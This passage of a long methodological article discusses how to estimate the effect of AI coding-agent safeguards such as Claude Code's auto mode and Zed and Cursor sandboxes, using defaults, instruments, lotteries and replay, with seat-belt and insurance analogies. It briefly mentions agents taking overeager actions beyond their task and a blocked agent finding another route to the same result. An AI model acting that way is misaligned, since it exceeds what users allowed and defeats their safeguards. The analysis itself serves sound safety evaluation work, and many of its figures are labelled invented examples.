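| Users whose administrator had pinned a default | Nothing |
| Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode stayed opt-in, although Enterprise administrators could make it the default |

The change therefore mainly moved people who had never chosen a mode and had been starting in Manual. Subscribers who had made bypass mode their default kept it unless they accepted a prompt, so researchers could learn little from the new default's estimated effect about what people gain by leaving bypass mode.

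Anthropic justified the change partly by comparing flagged sessions from May and June, when most people in auto mode had presumably chosen it or worked for someone who had. Even without selection bias, that comparison would estimate the effect only for those people, and subscribers who had never opened the settings could respond quite differently.

An analyst with Anthropic's records could compare subscribers' losses before and after 14 August. However, Anthropic stopped charging them for the classifier's extra usage on 7 August, which may have led some to try auto mode early. The announcement reported that testers had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which may have made some readers more careful whichever mode they used. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) also lists the new default among that week's changes. Leaving out the week before the switch would be safer,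 but that wouldn't remove any lasting effects of the announcement or the lower price.

Enterprise accounts provide a rough comparison group because auto mode stayed opt-in for them. Suppose losses fall from 16 to 13 per 1,000 among subscribers and from 12 to 11 among Enterprise users, while the share using auto mode rises by 55 points and 5 points. In this invented example, the estimated effect of auto mode is:

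[(13 − 16) − (11 − 12)] ÷ (0.55 − 0.05) = −4 per 1,000

This difference-in-differences estimate is correct only if the two groups had parallel trends and auto mode has the same effect on the Enterprise users who adopted it. Both assumptions are doubtful. Enterprise customers probably have more production systems, and they didn't get the price cut at the same time. The comparison might also cover only a short period, because Anthropic planned to extend the default to these customers within about a month.

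If Anthropic had randomly chosen which subscribers saw the one-time prompt, the prompt would have provided another comparison: an encouragement experiment among people who had set their own default. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose who saw the prompt.

#### What randomising the switch would have added

Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by picking some eligible subscribers at random and changing their default a few months later than everyone else's. Both groups would have had the same announcement, prices and models, so any difference between them would have come from the new default or from chance. Users in the delayed group could still have turned on auto mode themselves.

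At the loss rates in the invented population, delaying the change for about 12,000 users would have been enough if the company had moved a million others. Anthropic would still have needed a fairer way to measure losses than counting only flagged sessions.

A random delay would also have shown whether some users were worse off. In an invented example, 80% of the people Anthropic moved had been approving commands by reflex, and auto mode reduces their losses from 10 to 6 per 1,000. The other 20% had been reading each command carefully, and their losses rise from 3 to 5. Losses fall by 2.8 per 1,000 on average, so the average alone would not reveal the harm to careful reviewers. An analyst could find it by comparing the randomised groups separately among people who had often rejected commands before August and people who rarely had. If the company then left careful reviewers in Manual, the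 average reduction across all these users would grow to 3.2 per 1,000.

#### Later extensions

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. Plan type again determined who would get the new default, so treating the extension as an experiment has the same weaknesses as treating the August change as one.

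According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code is auto mode from version 2.1.283. An analyst would therefore need both the software version and the plan to work out which default applied to a session. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how the August or October change affected losses.

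### Defaults at Zed and Cursor

Zed's change was simpler, because it turned its sandbox on for all users from release 1.14. By default, commands in the sandbox can't write outside the project, change git's internal files or reach the network. An agent can ask the user for most of these permissions but has to give a reason. People whose agents often need the internet will probably notice the sandbox quickly because of these requests, while others might not notice it for months.

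Zed announced the sandbox and its default in the same post. If it never offered the sandbox as an opt-in feature, Zed can't tell from its records who would have turned it on without the default. It could find out by randomly turning the default off for some new users, but that would remove protection it already considers worthwhile. Randomly delaying the safeguard for some users before everyone has it is much easier to justify.

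The default also doesn't protect everyone. Linux users need a working copy of the program Bubblewrap, and on Windows the sandbox works only in WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows. An analyst who counted everyone on release 1.14 as protected would underestimate how well the sandbox works where it runs. Zed's announcement doesn't report whether losses fell.

Cursor provides an estimate of a default's effect on output, though not on safety. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Sarkar compared organisations that were already using Cursor before it released its agent with organisations that didn't use Cursor during the study. After Cursor made the agent the default mode in its editor, the first group's rate of merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to the trend in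 the second.

This is better than comparing developers who use the agent with colleagues who don't, because the result doesn't depend on which developers within an organisation chose to use it. But the organisations chose whether to use Cursor, and those that did may have been growing faster. They also got any other improvements Cursor made during the period, while the comparison group did not. The 39% could therefore include the effects of better models or the agent's release, as well as of making it the default. To isolate the effect of the default, Cursor would have had to give the same agent to two random groups of organisations and make it the default in only one.

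The study's closest measure of safety is the share of pull requests that developers later reversed, which didn't change significantly. Schulz doesn't give an interval, so the share may have changed modestly in either direction. Even if it stayed the same, 39% more merged pull requests would mean 39% more reversals. Reversals also reflect only problems in merged code, so they wouldn't include a deleted database or a leaked key.

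## Using instruments that nobody randomised

If nobody ran an experiment, an analyst can look for an event that gave some users the safeguard and not others. For example, a sandbox may reach one operating system before another, or an administrator may choose a setting for a whole company. The event can serve as an instrument if it meets the same conditions as a random prompt. It must change adoption, be unrelated to users' own risk, and affect losses only through adoption. Without randomisation, the analyst has to argue that the event is unrelated to users' risk, based on what she knows about why it happened.

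### Seat belt laws

People who wear seat belts differ from people who don't, so comparing their death rates doesn't show how belts affect deaths. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses American state laws as instruments. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had passed one. Some laws had "primary enforcement", which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, while others had "secondary enforcement", which let police fine unbelted drivers only if they had stopped them for something else.

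Cohen and Einav used two-stage least squares, which consists of two regressions:

belt use = a + b × laws + c × other factors + error

deaths = d + β × predicted belt use + g × other factors + error

The first regression predicts each state's belt use from its laws and other factors, such as income, speed limits, the state and the year. The second relates deaths to this prediction rather than to actual belt use. The prediction rises when a state passes a law, but not when drivers buckle up because the roads have become more dangerous, so β should reflect the effect of belts on deaths. For an agent safeguard, adoption replaces belt use and losses replace deaths. With one yes-or-no instrument and no other factors, β is the Wald ratio. Running the second step as an ordinary regression gives the wrong standard errors, so analysts should let statistical software run both steps together.

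The table shows how deaths per mile driven changed for each 1% rise in belt use.

| Method | Deaths of people in cars (standard error) | Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all states and years | +0.114% (0.029) | +0.158% (0.056) |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.053% (0.022) | −0.119% (0.058) |
| The same, with laws as instruments | −0.133% (0.047) | −0.042% (0.121) |

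In the first row, higher seat belt use is associated with more deaths, probably because people in states with dangerous roads are more likely both to wear belts and to die in accidents. Comparing each state with itself over time removes lasting differences between states, and using the instruments then more than doubles the estimated benefit. Selection explains only part of that increase. Cohen and Einav attribute about half of it to errors in the surveys of belt use, which pull an ordinary estimate towards zero.

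If seat belts made drivers careless, more people outside the car would die, because belts can't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in these deaths, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The same approach detected careless driving in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004), which concluded that car insurance increased traffic deaths.

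Laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and laws with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing of each law depended mainly on politics and the legislative calendar, and they found no sign that laws followed a rise or fall in deaths.

The exclusion restriction is harder to defend, since a state may launch a road safety campaign along with its law. In one version of the model, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% after a primary law, even when the researchers accounted for belt use. They couldn't explain the increase, which disappeared in another version. But if the laws affect pedestrians in some unknown way, they may affect people in cars in the same way.

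Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Their estimate with the instruments was −0.227% (standard error 0.091), larger than the original but less precise. They also found that before a primary law took effect, death rates in cars had followed the same trend as in other states. Those rates then fell by about 5% in the year the law took effect and by about 9% after four or more years. The results for secondary laws were weaker and varied with the method.

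### Platform and plan at Cursor

Agent safeguards also reach different users at different times. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* announced that version 2.0 would run agents' commands in a sandbox by default on macOS. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the change at first covered the individual plans, Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra, but not Team or Enterprise. By February 2026 the sandbox also ran on Linux and Windows.

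The order probably had little to do with users' accident rates. Haugland explains that macOS already had a suitable sandboxing tool, while on Linux Cursor had to assemble one from parts of the operating system, and on Windows it had to run the Linux version inside WSL2. But Mac users may differ from Linux users, who perhaps manage more servers. People who pay for their own plan may also differ from people whose employer pays.

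In this invented example, the sandbox becomes the default for Mac users on individual plans, and 85% of them keep it. Nobody else can get it. A better model also prevents two losses per 1,000 users in every group, and an unrelated fix prevents one more per 1,000 Mac users.

| Invented group | Losses per 1,000 before release | Losses per 1,000 after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac, individual plan | 19 | 9.55 | −9.45 |
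| Linux, individual plan | 23 | 21 | −2 |
| Mac, company plan | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| Linux, company plan | 17 | 15 | −2 |

If the analyst uses platform as the instrument and looks only at individual plans after the release, her estimate is (9.55 − 21) ÷ 0.85 = −13.5 per 1,000.

A placebo test would reveal the problem. She repeats the calculation with losses from before the release, when the true effect of the sandbox must be zero, and gets (19 − 23) ÷ 0.85 = −4.7. Mac users were already safer. Comparing changes instead of levels removes this gap and gives (−9.45 + 2) ÷ 0.85 = −8.8, which still includes the Mac-only fix. The company plans show how large that was, because Mac users there improved by one more loss per 1,000 than Linux users did. Subtracting it gives:

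[(−9.45 + 2) − (−3 + 2)] ÷ 0.85 = −7.6

This is correct for the 85% of users who have the sandbox, a group that includes the always-takers. Unlike a prompt or default experiment, staggered availability can measure the effect on always-takers, because for a while some people who would have chosen the sandbox couldn't get it.

The estimate would be wrong if something else changed only for Mac users on individual plans. The analyst can look for signs of this by running the same calculation on two earlier months, which should give roughly zero. Both months should come before version 1.7, not just before version 2.0, because Cursor already offered the sandbox as a beta in 1.7.

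Cursor 2.0 also introduced a new coding model and let users run up to eight agents at once. If these features reached every group and affected them all equally, the subtraction removes their effects. But people on individual plans may have tried eight agents sooner than people at companies, and on Macs they would have done so with a sandbox.

The analyst also needs to know whose commands ran in the sandbox. At first, some models didn't support it, and Cursor fell back on its older list of pre-approved commands for anyone who chose one of those models. She should therefore treat everyone in the eligible group as having access and measure separately how many used the sandbox.

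### An administrator's setting

An administrator can change the setting for a whole company at once, so the administrator's choice is a strong instrument. But that choice still depends partly on how cautious the company is, and companies usually change other things at the same time.

Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees while standardising how it develops software. Vorwerck adds that the company monitors its agents through telemetry, and that its platform engineering manager told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He thinks the standard workflows are possible only because of auto mode, so any losses they prevent might reasonably count as part of its effect. But the monitoring could prevent losses without auto mode, so an analyst who ignored it would overestimate auto mode's effect.

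Other customers combine safeguards too. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletion outright, and Gusto routes agents' connections to outside tools through a system that inspects them.

The administrator's tools encourage this. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* presents permission rules, sandboxing and restrictions on outside tools as one set of decisions, and recommends training courses for developers. The example policy in Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* both blocks certain commands and stops users from bypassing permission checks. Anthropic has also added a setting that prevents sandboxed commands from reading credential files, and a security team might well turn it on at the same time as the sandbox.

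An analyst could look for companies that changed only the safeguard. Cursor gives Enterprise customers a log of administrators' changes to settings, where she could see what other settings changed that week, but not whether there was a training session or a new backup policy. She would also need many companies, because at the invented population's rates, 550 people would have about ten serious losses in the month before a default like this one and about seven in the month after, a fall that could easily be due to chance.

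### Colleagues' use

Colleagues' use strongly predicted who tried a new agent at Microsoft, but it probably fails the other two conditions for an instrument.

Members of a team tend to do similar work. If a team maintains a production database, its members may all turn on a sandbox because they face the same danger, even if none of them influences the others. A placebo test might help detect this, since a team with risky work would probably have had more losses before the sandbox existed.

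Colleagues also change how people work. Murphy-Hill et al. surveyed Microsoft developers, who described using agents to write documentation and build tools for their teams. A colleague who uses a sandbox might also share a safer deployment script or talk about the time an agent deleted his files. Either could prevent losses among teammates who never turn the sandbox on. A manager who uses the sandbox may also tell everyone to be more careful.

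The association is also weaker than it looks. If 2% of engineers whose colleagues didn't use the agent would have tried it in a given week, then 216% higher odds mean about 6% of engineers with many colleagues who used it would have. That is a rise of only four percentage points.

### Why small rises in take-up are a problem

Before relying on an instrument, the analyst should check that it predicts adoption. The usual measure is the F-statistic from the first regression. With one instrument, this is:

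F = (rise in take-up ÷ standard error of the rise)²

A common rule of thumb is an F of at least 10, though some econometricians recommend a much higher value. For the seat belt laws, Anderson and colleagues found values of 21 and 32 in the original period, depending on the model, and over 50 with data up to 2019. When F is low, predicted adoption partly reflects chance patterns in who chose the safeguard. The estimate then tends to move towards the biased comparison that the instrument was supposed to replace, and its confidence interval can be too narrow.

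A high F doesn't make an instrument valid. Anything else that connects the instrument with losses distorts the estimate by:

error = other difference in losses ÷ rise in take-up

The table shows a hypothetical case in which the safeguard prevents five losses per 1,000 compliers, and users exposed to the instrument have 0.2 fewer losses per 1,000 for a reason other than the safeguard.

| Invented rise in take-up | Estimated effect per 1,000 compliers |
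|---|---|
| 65 points | −5.3 |
| 15 points | −6.3 |
| 5 points | −9 |
| 2 points | −15 |

In every row, the outside influence prevents only two losses per 10,000 users, but with a two-point rise it triples the estimate. If it added two losses per 10,000 users instead, the safeguard would appear, with the same two-point rise, to cause five losses per 1,000 compliers.

Telemetry can make such an instrument look strong. If take-up rises from 20% to 22% with 500,000 users in each group, F is about 600. The estimated effect would still have a 95% interval of roughly 24 losses per 1,000 in either direction. More data would narrow that interval but would not reduce the error from outside influences. The F-statistic can also be far too high if the analyst treats users as independent observations when the instrument varies only between companies. The analyst should cluster the standard errors by company,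 as Anderson and colleagues did by state.

### When to prefer an instrument to an adjusted comparison

An instrument deserves more trust than an adjusted comparison when its likely error is smaller than the selection bias that adjustment leaves behind:

other difference in losses ÷ rise in take-up < remaining selection bias

The analyst can't observe either side directly, but she can estimate a plausible size for each. The placebo test gives a rough figure for differences that existed before the safeguard became available. For other influences, such as a training course, she has to rely on what she knows about the users and the company.

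She can use a measured trait as a benchmark for the remaining selection bias. In the invented population, adjusting for access to live systems removed a bias of 9.4 losses per 1,000 users. If she thinks unmeasured traits matter about as much, she should prefer an instrument that raises take-up by 15 points only if other differences between the groups come to less than about 1.4 losses per 1,000 users. For an instrument that raises take-up by two points, the limit is about 0.2, and it would be very hard to defend a claim that the differences are that small.

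By this rule, colleagues' use is a poor instrument. An administrator's setting could work despite larger outside influences because it changes so many users' protection, but differences between companies may well be too large even for this instrument unless the analyst compares each company with itself over time. Cursor's staggered release looks the most promising of the three, provided the placebo test gives a result near zero and the confidence interval is narrow enough to be useful.

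The two methods can also give different estimates when both are correct, because the adjusted comparison measures the effect on all adopters and the instrument measures it only for people whose adoption it changed.

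## Separating who adopts from how adopters change

Even a correct estimate of a safeguard's effect doesn't show how much protection users lose by taking more risks. Insurance economists have a similar problem. People with generous car insurance may have more accidents because risky drivers buy more cover, which economists call adverse selection, or because cover makes drivers less careful, which they call moral hazard. The usual remedy for adverse selection is to charge risky customers more, while the usual remedy for moral hazard is to make customers pay part of each claim.

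### What a correlation can show

*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) proposes a simple test for whether customers have information that their insurer lacks. Among customers who look the same to the insurer, an analyst checks whether those with more cover have more accidents.

The test can't separate the two explanations, because either one would produce a positive correlation. Suppose fully insured drivers have ten accidents per 100 drivers a year and others have five. The fully insured drivers might have had ten even without full cover, or they might have had five without it and become careless once they had it. The insurer's records would look the same in both cases.

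A zero correlation is also ambiguous. Gan, Huang and Mayer point out in *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets* that the test fails when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Cautious people may buy more cover and also have fewer accidents, which can hide both adverse selection and moral hazard.

Both explanations can be true at once. In Swiss health insurance, everyone chooses from the same list of deductibles (the amount patients pay before their insurance starts to pay). *Separating Selection and Incentive Effects in Health Insurance* uses a statistical model of this system and attributes 75% of the link between cover and spending to selection and 25% to people's response to cover.

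The records of a safeguard are harder to interpret, because insurance only pays for losses while a safeguard also prevents them. The gap between adopters and non-adopters therefore has three parts. In the invented population, per 1,000 users a month:

naive comparison = selection bias − protection with behaviour unchanged + losses from extra risk-taking

+10.25 = 26.25 − 24 + 8

The selection-bias identity combined the last two parts into a single effect of −16. Many other combinations would add up to +10.25, so an analyst needs a design that changes one part while holding the others fixed.

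### Drivers who chose to be monitored

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated selection from changed behaviour by following people after a feature was switched off. They studied an American car insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and could beep when it detected behaviour that would count against the driver. Drivers got a small discount for joining, and the insurer later adjusted their premiums based on their driving.

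The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. In the first six months, drivers who completed the programme had 0.014 fewer claims each than comparable unmonitored drivers, a large gap given that the average across all drivers was about 0.05. To estimate how much of the gap came from changed behaviour, Jin and Vasserman used difference-in-differences, comparing these drivers' claims during and after monitoring.

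Monitored drivers had 0.009 (23%) fewer claims while the device was in the car. Changed behaviour therefore explains 64% of the first-period gap of 0.014 claims (0.009 ÷ 0.014). The other 36% comes from selection, because safer drivers were more likely to join. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, and the researchers estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have cut claims by about 30%.

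The method assumes parallel trends between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Jin and Vasserman had no claims from before the drivers joined the insurer, so they tested this on later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no sign that the groups were diverging. However, some drivers may have learned lasting habits from the device, which would have kept their claims low after it was removed. The estimate of selection would then include part of that improvement.

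Dropouts are another possible problem, because about 27% of the drivers who started monitoring didn't finish, and the main analysis counts them as unmonitored. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told drivers what discount to expect. Accidents don't seem to have made drivers quit, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims occurred within a week of a driver leaving.

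The findings don't apply to sandboxes. A monitor that rewards safe driving attracts safe drivers and encourages them to take more care, but a sandbox may attract people with dangerous work and encourage them to take less. The method also needs an extra step to separate two effects. Removing the monitor changed only drivers' incentives, but removing a sandbox would also remove its protection, so the rise in losses would reflect both the change in incentives and the lost protection.

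### A lottery among applicants

A company can measure selection directly if more people want a safeguard than it can supply. Suppose it runs sandboxes on its own servers and has room for only half the users who apply. It can draw the winners at random, then follow both winners and losers from the date of the draw. In the invented population, the applicants are the always-takers:

| Invented group | Losses per 1,000 users |
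|---|---|
| Applicants who won the draw | 24 |
| Applicants who lost it | 40 |
| Non-applicants | 13.75 |

Winners and losers all wanted the sandbox, so the difference between them, 24 − 40 = −16, is the sandbox's effect on adopters. Selection bias is the difference between losing applicants and non-applicants, 40 − 13.75 = +26.25, because neither group has the sandbox.

A lottery can measure the effect on the kind of people who already have the safeguard, which prompts and defaults can't. It also needs far fewer users, because applicants have more losses to prevent and nearly all the winners use what they asked for. About 1,900 winners and 1,900 losers would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 424,000 users per group for the prompt in the invented example. If some winners never turned the sandbox on, the analyst would divide the difference in losses between the two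 groups by the difference in take-up, as with a prompt.

The estimates assume that losing the draw doesn't change how people work. The developers in METR's study held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and applicants who lose the draw might similarly put off a risky migration until they get a sandbox. If this cut their losses from 40 to 30, the effect would appear to be −6 and the selection bias +16.25. These would still add up to +10.25, so the company couldn't detect the mistake from the total. It could ask applicants about their planned work before the draw and check afterwards whether those who lost had postponed more of it than those who won.

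Applicants may also differ from people who would use a freely available switch. Someone who fills in a form and waits for a result probably wants the safeguard more than someone who clicks a button.

### Protection that users can and cannot see

The lottery's −16 still combines the sandbox's protection with users' response to it. A company can separate the two by randomly dividing non-adopters into three groups. The first keeps the sandbox off, the second gets it without being told, and the third gets it and is told.

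| Invented non-adopters | Losses per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Safeguard off | 13.75 |
| Safeguard on, not announced | 5.5 |
| Safeguard on and announced | 6.875 |

The unannounced group behaves as before, so protection alone prevents 13.75 − 5.5 = 8.25 losses per 1,000. The announcement leads people to take more risks, which adds back 6.875 − 5.5 = 1.375. The offset share is the part of the protection that users' changed behaviour cancels out:

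offset share = 1.375 ÷ 8.25 = one sixth

This calculation requires that nobody in the announced group switches the safeguard off. If the never-takers could switch it off, they would, and the group's losses would be about 9.7 per 1,000. The offset share would then appear to be about a half, although most of the extra losses would come from people who had no protection. The company could lock the safeguard on for a month, but it should let people switch it off if it stops their tools from working, and report how many did.

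The silent group must also stay unaware of the safeguard. Users may notice a sandbox the first time it blocks a command. If half the silent group noticed it from the start and behaved like the announced group, the estimated offset share would fall from 17% to 9%. Some safeguards can't be silent at all. Manual approval works by interrupting the user, and a checkpoint is useless to users who don't know they can rewind, unless the company tells them after a loss.

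Measuring the offset share takes many more users than measuring the protection. Detecting the 8.25 losses prevented would take about 2,200 people per group, while detecting the 1.375 added back would take about 51,000. Even then, the 95% interval for the offset share would run from about 6% to 28%.

### Why adopters may respond more than other users

Among the invented always-takers, protection alone would prevent 24 losses per 1,000, but riskier behaviour adds back eight. Their offset share is therefore one third, twice that of non-adopters. An analyst who applied the non-adopters' one sixth to always-takers would expect the safeguard to prevent 20 losses per 1,000, when it prevents 16. Applying one third to non-adopters would underestimate the effect, predicting 5.5 losses prevented per 1,000 instead of 6.875.

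Adopters may change their behaviour more than non-adopters would, because they chose the feature in order to make that change. Someone who plans to stop watching her agent gains more from a sandbox than someone who will keep reading every command. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on moral hazard in health insurance*, found a similar pattern in the health insurance choices of workers at Alcoa, an American aluminium producer.

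In 2004, Alcoa began introducing health plans that required workers to pay more of their own medical bills. It could change a union's plans only when that union's contract expired, so some workers got the new plans years before others. Einav and colleagues compared the change in medical spending among workers who had switched with the change among those who had not. Using data up to 2006, they estimated that the new plans cut spending by about $590 a year per employee, including spending on covered family members.

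Workers in both groups chose from several plans, so this comparison couldn't show how each worker responded to a particular plan. Einav and colleagues therefore built a model of about 4,500 workers' choices and spending in 2003 and 2004. In a simplified version with a constant rate of cost sharing:

spending = λ + ω × (1 − c)

Here λ is what a worker would spend without insurance, ω is how much more he would spend with full insurance, and c is the share of each bill he pays. The average λ was about $4,340 and the average ω about $1,330, so a worker with these values who paid 10% of each bill would spend 4,340 + 1,330 × 0.9 = $5,537. People with a high λ want generous cover because they expect to be ill, while people with a high ω want it because they expect to use more care once it is cheaper. The researchers call the second reason "selection on moral hazard".

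In the model, moving every worker from a plan with no deductible to one with a high deductible ($3,000 for family cover) would reduce spending by $348 on average. But the median reduction would be only $48 and the standard deviation $749, so a minority of workers would account for most of the saving.

Those workers would also be the least likely to choose the high-deductible plan. If prices led 10% of workers to choose it, their spending would fall by just over $130 each. A trial that assigned plans at random could measure the $348 correctly and still overstate the saving from offering the plan as an option by a factor of more than 2.5.

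The model also suggests that workers' expected response mattered about as much to their choice of plan as their health did. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of ω lowered the share choosing the high-deductible plan by 23 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the same move in expected health spending.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as that workers' beliefs about their future health are correct. The difference in spending in 2003 and 2004 was too imprecise to reveal much about individual responses on its own. The researchers found similarly varied responses when they assumed that insurance changes spending by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. This makes the finding of varied responses more convincing, though all the workers were at one company.

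It isn't known whether agent users choose safeguards in the same way. Cautious people might adopt a sandbox without changing their behavior, which would make adopters' offset share smaller than everyone else's. A company therefore has to measure the share separately for the users its decision will affect.

### Which behaviour to record

An experiment can detect a response with far fewer users if it measures common behaviours rather than losses. Suppose 10% of users in the silent group and 12% in the announced group give the agent a task on a live system during the month. Detecting this difference would take about 3,800 users per group, compared with 51,000 for losses.

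The risk of each task is the most direct measure. The analyst should grade it by what the agent could damage and whether the damage could be undone. The grade should use only what was known before the agent started, because how a task turns out depends on luck as well as behaviour.

The analyst should also record how much access each user grants and the date of each change. Access includes the folders, credentials and websites the agent can reach and the commands the user has approved in advance. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than granting access to sensitive data or permission for destructive actions. A user who starts granting either of these after the announcement has probably changed her behaviour more than one who adds another project folder.

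Time spent reviewing is harder to measure. According to Salerno and colleagues, some practitioners set limits in advance, others watch the agent work, and others check the result afterwards. A user who stops reading prompts but carefully inspects the finished code would look careless if the analyst timed only the prompts. A sandbox can also reduce total review time just by removing prompts. The analyst should therefore measure the time per prompt, adjusted for command length, and add the time users spend looking at the agent's changes.

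The number of approvals is a poor measure of care because people often approve prompts without reading them closely. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

### Replaying logged actions

A company can also estimate how much a safeguard protects when behaviour stays the same by replaying actions that agents took without it. Engineers rebuild the files and settings as they were before each action, replace real credentials and services with dummies, and run the action again with the safeguard on to see whether it would have prevented the loss. Anthropic did this on a small scale in an early test of auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, although it tested only whether the classifier would block each action.

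Replay is especially useful after a lottery, because applicants know whether they won and so can't be protected without knowing it. In the invented example, applicants who lost the lottery have 40 losses per 1,000. Suppose replay shows that the sandbox would have prevented 24 of those losses, leaving 16. Winners have 24 losses per 1,000 rather than 16, so their changed behaviour accounts for the extra eight. The offset share is those eight divided by the 24 prevented losses, or one third.

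The replayed actions must come from people without the safeguard, because winners already take more risks. Replaying winners' actions would show how well the sandbox protects people who have changed their behaviour. If the extra risks raise losses by half with or without the sandbox, winners would have had 60 losses per 1,000 without it, and replaying their actions would give an estimate of 36 losses prevented rather than 24.

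Replay can also overstate protection, because a blocked agent may find another route to the same result. Suppose the agent would have done so in a quarter of the 24 cases that replay counts as prevented losses. The sandbox would then prevent only 18 losses and leave 22, so changed behaviour would explain two of the winners' 24 losses. The true offset share would be 11%, but a simple replay would give one third. Letting the agent continue after each block, instead of replaying one command at a time, would catch some of these cases. The replay should use the model version that took the original action, since a newer one might respond differently.

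The gaps in telemetry also limit what engineers can replay. They often need file contents to judge a loss, and the company needs users' permission to use the contents for that purpose.

### Limits on withholding and hiding protection

A company must never falsely tell a group of users that they have the safeguard, even though this would isolate the effect of changed behaviour on losses. If believing they were protected raised unprotected always-takers' losses by half, from 40 to 60 per 1,000, the company's false statement would have caused the extra 20. Telling users that they might be protected when the company knows they aren't is a milder version of the same deception, and it could also lead them to take more risks.

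Hiding a safeguard that is actually running is easier to justify, but it still changes how someone's computer behaves. The company should disclose in advance that it tests safeguards, answer honestly if a user asks what is running, and let anyone whose work breaks leave the test. It must also announce the end of the test before switching the safeguard off, because some users will have discovered it by then and may be relying on it.

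When capacity is limited, a lottery decides who is protected without reducing the number of people protected. Delaying access when the company could protect everyone does reduce that number, so it needs a stronger reason. For 1,900 of the invented applicants, a one-month delay would lead to about 30 extra serious losses. That might be defensible if the company didn't know whether the safeguard worked and was about to impose it on a million people, but not if it already had good evidence of a benefit.

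Any delay should be as short as the analysis allows, and nobody should lose a safeguard they already have. The company should tell applicants who lose the lottery plainly that they are unprotected and suggest other precautions, such as backups. It should do this even though the warning may make them more careful and so reduce the safeguard's measured effect. The company could also give immediate access to applicants whose agents can reach production systems, though it could then not use the lottery to estimate the safeguard's effect for them.
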